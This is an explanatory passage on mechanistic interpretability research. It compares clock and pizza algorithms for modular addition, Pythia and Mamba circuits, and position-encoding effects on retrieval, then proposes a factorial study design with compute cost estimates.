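The midpoint lies on a line through the centre of the circle, at half the angle of the answer. Doubling the angle gives the answer. The network can do this without multiplying its inputs, because $|\cos t|-|\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$, and a ReLU layer can easily compute absolute values. The logit for $c$ is then approximately

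$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b-c).$$

On an ordinary clock face, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90 degrees. The clock algorithm adds these angles to get 390 degrees, which is equivalent to 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock. The midpoint between the two positions is (0.25, 0.067), at an angle of 15 degrees. Doubling that angle also gives 30 degrees.

The pizza algorithm fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the midpoint can't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. No two numbers are exactly opposite modulo 59, but those that are nearly opposite have midpoints close to the centre, which produce weak logits. Using several circles reduces this problem because a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle can be close together on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only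 one circle in a pizza network, it got 32.8% of sums right, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

### Changing attention strength and width

Zhong and colleagues then varied how much the network could use attention. If $M$ is the usual table of attention weights and $J$ is a table of ones, they used

$$M'=\alpha M+(1-\alpha)J.$$

This is ordinary attention when $\alpha=1$. With $\alpha=0$, every position gets the same weight whatever the input, so attention can no longer multiply one number by another.

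*The Clock and the Pizza* classifies the trained networks with two measures. The first compares how the logits respond to small changes in each input. The pizza algorithm treats the inputs symmetrically, and the two responses were 99% similar in a typical constant-attention network and 33% similar in a typical network with ordinary attention. The second measures how little the logit of the right answer depends on the distance between $a$ and $b$, on a scale from 0 to 1. The constant-attention network scored 0.17 and the ordinary-attention network scored 0.85.

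Networks with weak attention learned the pizza pattern and those with strong attention learned the clock pattern, with a sharp transition between them. As width increased from 32 to 512 dimensions, the transition moved to stronger attention, so at some fixed attention strengths, widening the network was enough to change the learned pattern from clock to pizza. Zhong and colleagues suggest that wider linear layers can do more, while attention benefits less from the added width because it still supplies only one number for each pair of positions.

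The design is strong because the task stayed the same, every network compared reached 100% accuracy on held-out sums, and the researchers varied attention strength gradually instead of comparing two fixed architectures. But the comparison covers only networks whose embeddings form circles, which were 34% of the one-layer transformers and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. The rest used other solutions. If attention strength also affects which networks form circles, filtering the runs could distort the comparison.

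### Were there two algorithms?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, dispute what changed at the transition. They argue that the clock and the pizza are two implementations of one more abstract algorithm. Each neuron responds to numbers close together on its circle, which narrows down the answer. Neurons with other values of $k$ narrow it down differently, and together they identify it. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, by which the remainders after dividing by 7 and by 13 identify any whole number below 91. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in transformers and in networks without attention, with one to four layers. On their account, attention affects how the network implements the algorithm but not which algorithm it learns.

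Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, go further and conclude that the clock doesn't occur in practice. They analysed all the neurons that share a value of $k$ together. Before the ReLU, the value of each first-layer neuron is approximately

$$\cos(wa+\phi_L)+\cos(wb+\phi_R),$$

where the phases $\phi_L$ and $\phi_R$ say which values of $a$ and $b$ excite it most. If the two phases are equal in every neuron, the group as a whole encodes only the sum of the two points on the circle. These sums fill a disc, as in the pizza algorithm. If the phases are independent, the group encodes both points separately, and its states form a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut). The clock algorithm would produce a circle.

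Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained hundreds of networks with each architecture. With both constant and ordinary attention, they found that the phases were mostly equal, so the states formed discs. They also examined the clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Its states formed a disc too, with two directions accounting for more than 99% of their variance.

Networks with the two kinds of attention still differ strongly on the first of Zhong and colleagues' measures, the symmetry of the responses to the two inputs. It isn't clear that attention causes this, because in the new experiments the networks with ordinary attention were trained with three times the learning rate and 25 times the weight decay of the others. Attention strength may affect the trained networks, but the difference is no longer good evidence that they learn different algorithms.

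The same experiments show a clearer effect of architecture. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained two kinds of network without attention. One adds the two embeddings before passing them on, which produced discs, and the other places them side by side, which produced tori. In the first design a disc is unavoidable, because each neuron applies the same weights to both numbers and so must respond to them with the same phase. The second design could also produce a disc by learning equal weights for the two numbers, so its torus is a small example of training settling on one of several solutions that the architecture permits.

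### A transformer and Mamba

Language models allow a less controlled version of this comparison. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) compared Pythia-160M with Mamba-130M, which has no attention. Each Mamba layer first mixes a token with the few tokens just before it (a local convolution), then updates a fixed-size running state that carries information forward through the text. The two models have the same tokenizer, the same training dataset (the Pile) and streams of equal width, which removes several of the usual confounds. However, different groups trained them, and their training recipes were not identical.

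Wang and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of Pythia and Mamba. For each Pythia feature, they searched all Mamba layers for the feature whose activity correlated best with it over a million tokens. They repeated the search with three other targets.

| Where they searched for a match | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| A random autoencoder | below 0.20 |
| Mamba | 0.681 |
| Pythia trained from another seed | 0.725 |
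| The same Pythia model, with autoencoders retrained | 0.806 |

Retraining the autoencoders alone lowers the score from a perfect 1 to 0.806. Changing the language model's seed as well lowers it by a further 0.081, and switching to Mamba lowers it by another 0.044, so by this measure architecture matters less than the seed. Matching features also tended to sit at similar relative depths. For example, a feature in layer 4 of Pythia's 12 typically matched one around layer 8 of Mamba's 24.

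The architecture may make more difference than these results suggest. Mamba has twice as many layers, so the search had about twice as many features to choose from, making a close match more likely by chance. The closest matches were also mostly simple features that fire on a single token, and two models could share these while differing on anything more complicated. The correlations also compare when features are active, not how they affect the output.

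The circuit comparison addresses this last problem for one task. Wang and colleagues gave Mamba induction prompts, in which A is followed by B and later appears again, so the model should predict B. They patched activations along particular paths and measured the effect on the logit of B. The running state in layer 17 had the largest effect. The convolution in that layer combined A with B, and the running state carried the result forward to the second A. A transformer's induction circuit does much the same with two attention heads. They conclude that the two models use the same induction algorithm, though they compared the circuits by inspection and did not score their similarity.

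The one difference was where the models stored the information that A came before B. A transformer stores it at the position of B, while Mamba writes it into its state one token later. Wang and colleagues saw the same delay in early work on indirect object identification, and they don't know why it occurs. Nothing in the architecture requires it, since the convolution could combine A and B as soon as B arrives. The delay could therefore be a case of architecture-specific optimisation, but testing that would take several Mamba seeds and a version with a modified convolution. The delay also matters for transplants, because a researcher who looked for the information at B in both models would look one token too early in Mamba.

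### Experiments that change only the position encoding

The best controlled evidence on larger transformers concerns position encoding. Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, studied how models retrieve a fact from their prompt, such as which box contains a hat. They used activation patching within each model, with the two prompts arranged so that the new answer reveals the method of retrieval:

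- In the first prompt, the question is about the hat, which is in box A, and that is the first box listed.
- In the second prompt, box B is listed first, the hat is in box C, and the question is about an object in box D.
- If the model now answers B, the inserted state carried a position in the list. If it answers C, the state carried the word "hat". If it answers A, the state pointed directly to the original answer.

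Enouen and Galhotra call these methods positional, lexical and reflexive, and measure how much a model relies on position by

$$r=\frac{\text{positional}}{\text{lexical}+\text{reflexive}}.$$

The first test covered 22 released models from eight families. In the 13 models that apply the same RoPE scheme throughout, $r$ was at least 0.59. In the nine that vary position encoding between layers, it was at most 0.53. Released models can differ in more than position encoding, so the gap could have other causes.

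They therefore used three designs that another group had trained with the same settings, the same amount of text and 665 million parameters each. The first uses RoPE and attends to the whole context in every layer. The second restricts half the layers to a sliding window of 128 tokens. The third does the same and also removes RoPE from the layers that still attend to the whole context. The table shows the percentage of answers of each kind at two points in training.

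| Training length | Design | Positional | Lexical | Reflexive | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 tokens | RoPE throughout | 17.6 | 56.6 | 1.6 | 0.30 |
| | with sliding windows | 19.4 | 46.6 | 2.1 | 0.40 |
| | with windows, RoPE only in them | 10.0 | 68.6 | 1.4 | 0.14 |
| 32,000 tokens | RoPE throughout | 15.9 | 60.6 | 1.4 | 0.26 |
| | with sliding windows | 16.2 | 57.5 | 1.8 | 0.27 |
| | with windows, RoPE only in them | 9.5 | 71.9 | 1.3 | 0.13 |

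Using sliding windows alone didn't reduce reliance on position, but also removing RoPE from the other layers cut it by at least half. This is evidence that a single architectural choice changes how models retrieve information, though only in degree, since all three designs relied mostly on the lexical method in this task.

The experiment appears to include only one training run of each design. The 32,000-token models don't count as new seeds because they are continuations of the 16,000-token ones. The experiment also lacks a model with RoPE removed from half the layers but no sliding windows. Removing RoPE might have this effect only when the remaining layers are limited to attending to nearby tokens.

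Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Deconstructing Positional Information*, used five seeds and made a prediction in advance. Many position encodings add a term for distance to the attention score, while RoPE rotates the query and key, so that distance changes how their contents interact:

$$\text{additive: } q^\top k+b_{j-i},\qquad \text{RoPE: } q^\top R_{j-i}^{\top}k.$$

They expected this to concentrate the processing of position in a few heads. They then trained six-layer transformers with six kinds of position encoding to classify the distance between two marked words. With RoPE, removing one head in the first layer lowered accuracy by about 60%, while removing any other head had almost no effect. The model without position encoding showed no such pattern, but it also failed the task, so it had no working circuit to compare. Models with absolute position encodings, which came second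 in accuracy, are a better comparison.

A study also has to control the training data. In *Dissecting Multimodal In-Context Learning* (2026), replacing absolute encodings with RoPE weakened the previous-token and induction heads of small transformers, but sufficiently complex training data could make up for this, so the effect of the architecture depended on the data. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) analyses tasks that a transformer can solve either with an induction head or by copying from a fixed position, and examines how the structure of the training data determines which method it learns.

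None of these experiments isolates the effect of sharing key and value matrices between heads, of normalisation, or of mixture-of-experts layers, although the major model families differ in all three. Developers run controlled comparisons of architectures but often report only performance. *AdaRoPE* (2026), for example, compares models that differ only in position encoding and reports their loss and accuracy. Tracing circuits in the models from such comparisons would be much cheaper than training new models.

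### A factorial design

A full test requires training models with every combination of architecture and data. Two architectures and two datasets give four combinations, each of which needs several seeds. All the models need the same tokenizer, width and number of training tokens, and parameter counts as similar as the architectural change allows.

The learning rate is harder to equalise. A rate that works well for one architecture may work badly for the other, but tuning each separately introduces another difference, as in the later experiments on modular addition. One solution is to tune each separately, then train a few extra models of each architecture at the other's learning rate. If changing the learning rate alters the circuits as much as changing the architecture does, the difference can't be attributed to architecture.

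The researcher also has to choose checkpoints with similar accuracy and similar logit differences on the task, because a model that has barely learned the task may have a different circuit from one that has mastered it. Comparing the models at equal numbers of training tokens is also useful, because a difference that appears at equal tokens but disappears at equal accuracy suggests that one architecture learns the same circuit more slowly.

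Three comparisons then test different parts of the claim. The first extracts the subspaces each model uses for the task and checks whether they contain the same variables. The second uses the rank-correlation test to compare the order in which stages matter. The third transplants states between the models in both directions, with the usual controls. Two models might match on the first two comparisons but not the third, for instance because they store the same variable at different token positions, as Pythia and Mamba do.

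### An invented example

Suppose a study scores the similarity of every pair of models from 0 to 1 and gets these averages. The numbers are invented.

| | Same data | Different data |
|---|---|---|
| Same architecture, different seeds | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Different architecture | 0.55 | 0.50 |

Two seeds of the same model score 0.80, which is the reference point. Changing the data lowers the score by 0.80 − 0.72 = 0.08. Changing the architecture lowers it by 0.80 − 0.55 = 0.25, about three times as much. If the two effects added up, changing both would give 0.80 − 0.25 − 0.08 = 0.47. The actual score is 0.50, so there is little sign that the effect of architecture depends on the data. A score of 0.30 would have been a sign that it does.

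The sizes of these drops apply only to the changes in the study. Replacing one collection of web pages with another might lower the score by 0.08, while replacing it with computer code might lower it by 0.40. The average of 0.80 could also combine different scores for the two architectures. If seeds of the first scored 0.95 with each other and seeds of the second only 0.65, a score of 0.55 between architectures would be much less striking, because the second architecture's circuits already vary a lot from seed to seed.

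The number of seeds limits how confident the researcher can be. Each model appears in many pairs, so a standard test that treats the pairs as independent would overstate the evidence. A permutation test avoids this by reassigning the models' architecture labels at random. With five seeds of each architecture on one dataset, there are 126 ways to divide the ten models into two groups of five, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/126, or about 0.008. With three seeds of each, there are only ten ways, so even a perfect separation has a p-value of 0.1.

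### Predicting the circuit before training

A drop of 0.25 would show that architecture affects the circuit, but not which part of the architecture is responsible or why. For a stronger test, the researcher picks one element of the architecture, predicts from the mathematics which circuit it should favour, and writes down the task and the measurement before training any models. They then change only that element, retrain from several seeds, and check whether the predicted circuit appears.

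Position encoding is a good candidate to test. Enouen and Galhotra's result suggests that models will rely less on position as RoPE is removed from more of the layers that attend to the whole context. A researcher could train models with RoPE in all, two-thirds, one-third and none of those layers, and predict that $r$ will fall at each step. A steady fall across the four designs would be harder to explain by chance than a single difference between two. The study should also include a change that should not affect retrieval, because a measure that responds to every change would appear to confirm any prediction.

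Several results would count against architecture-specific optimisation for a given task:

- Models with different architectures are as similar as seeds of the same model, and the method does detect a difference between models known to use different circuits.
- The difference between two families disappears when both architectures are trained on the same data with the same tokenizer.
- The predicted circuit fails to appear, or appears just as often without the element that was supposed to favour it.
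- The other circuit turns out to be impossible in one architecture. Architecture would still be the cause, but training would have had no choice to make.

### What such a study would cost

For modular addition, the test takes very little compute. *Grokking on modular addition*, a public code repository, lists a training time of about 21 minutes per run on an L4, a modest data-centre GPU. At that speed, four cells with five seeds each would take seven hours. A scan of ten attention strengths and five widths, with ten seeds for each combination, would take 175 hours.

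Language models cost more. A common estimate of the computation needed for training is six operations per parameter per token. For a model like those in Enouen and Galhotra's controlled comparison, with 665 million parameters and 105 billion training tokens, that comes to

$$6\times(6.65\times10^{8})\times(1.05\times10^{11})\approx4.2\times10^{20}$$

operations. An H100 GPU running at 40% of its peak speed would need about 290 hours. Twenty such models would take about 5,800 GPU-hours, or roughly $15,000 if an hour costs $2.50. Long contexts would add to this, as would tuning runs and the analysis itself. That is within reach of many university groups.

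The same study would take far more computation at the scale of released models. Meta trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which by the same estimate takes some 1,700 times as much computation for a single model. A researcher could instead run the study at three or four smaller sizes and check whether the effect of changing the architecture grows, shrinks or stays the same as the models get larger.
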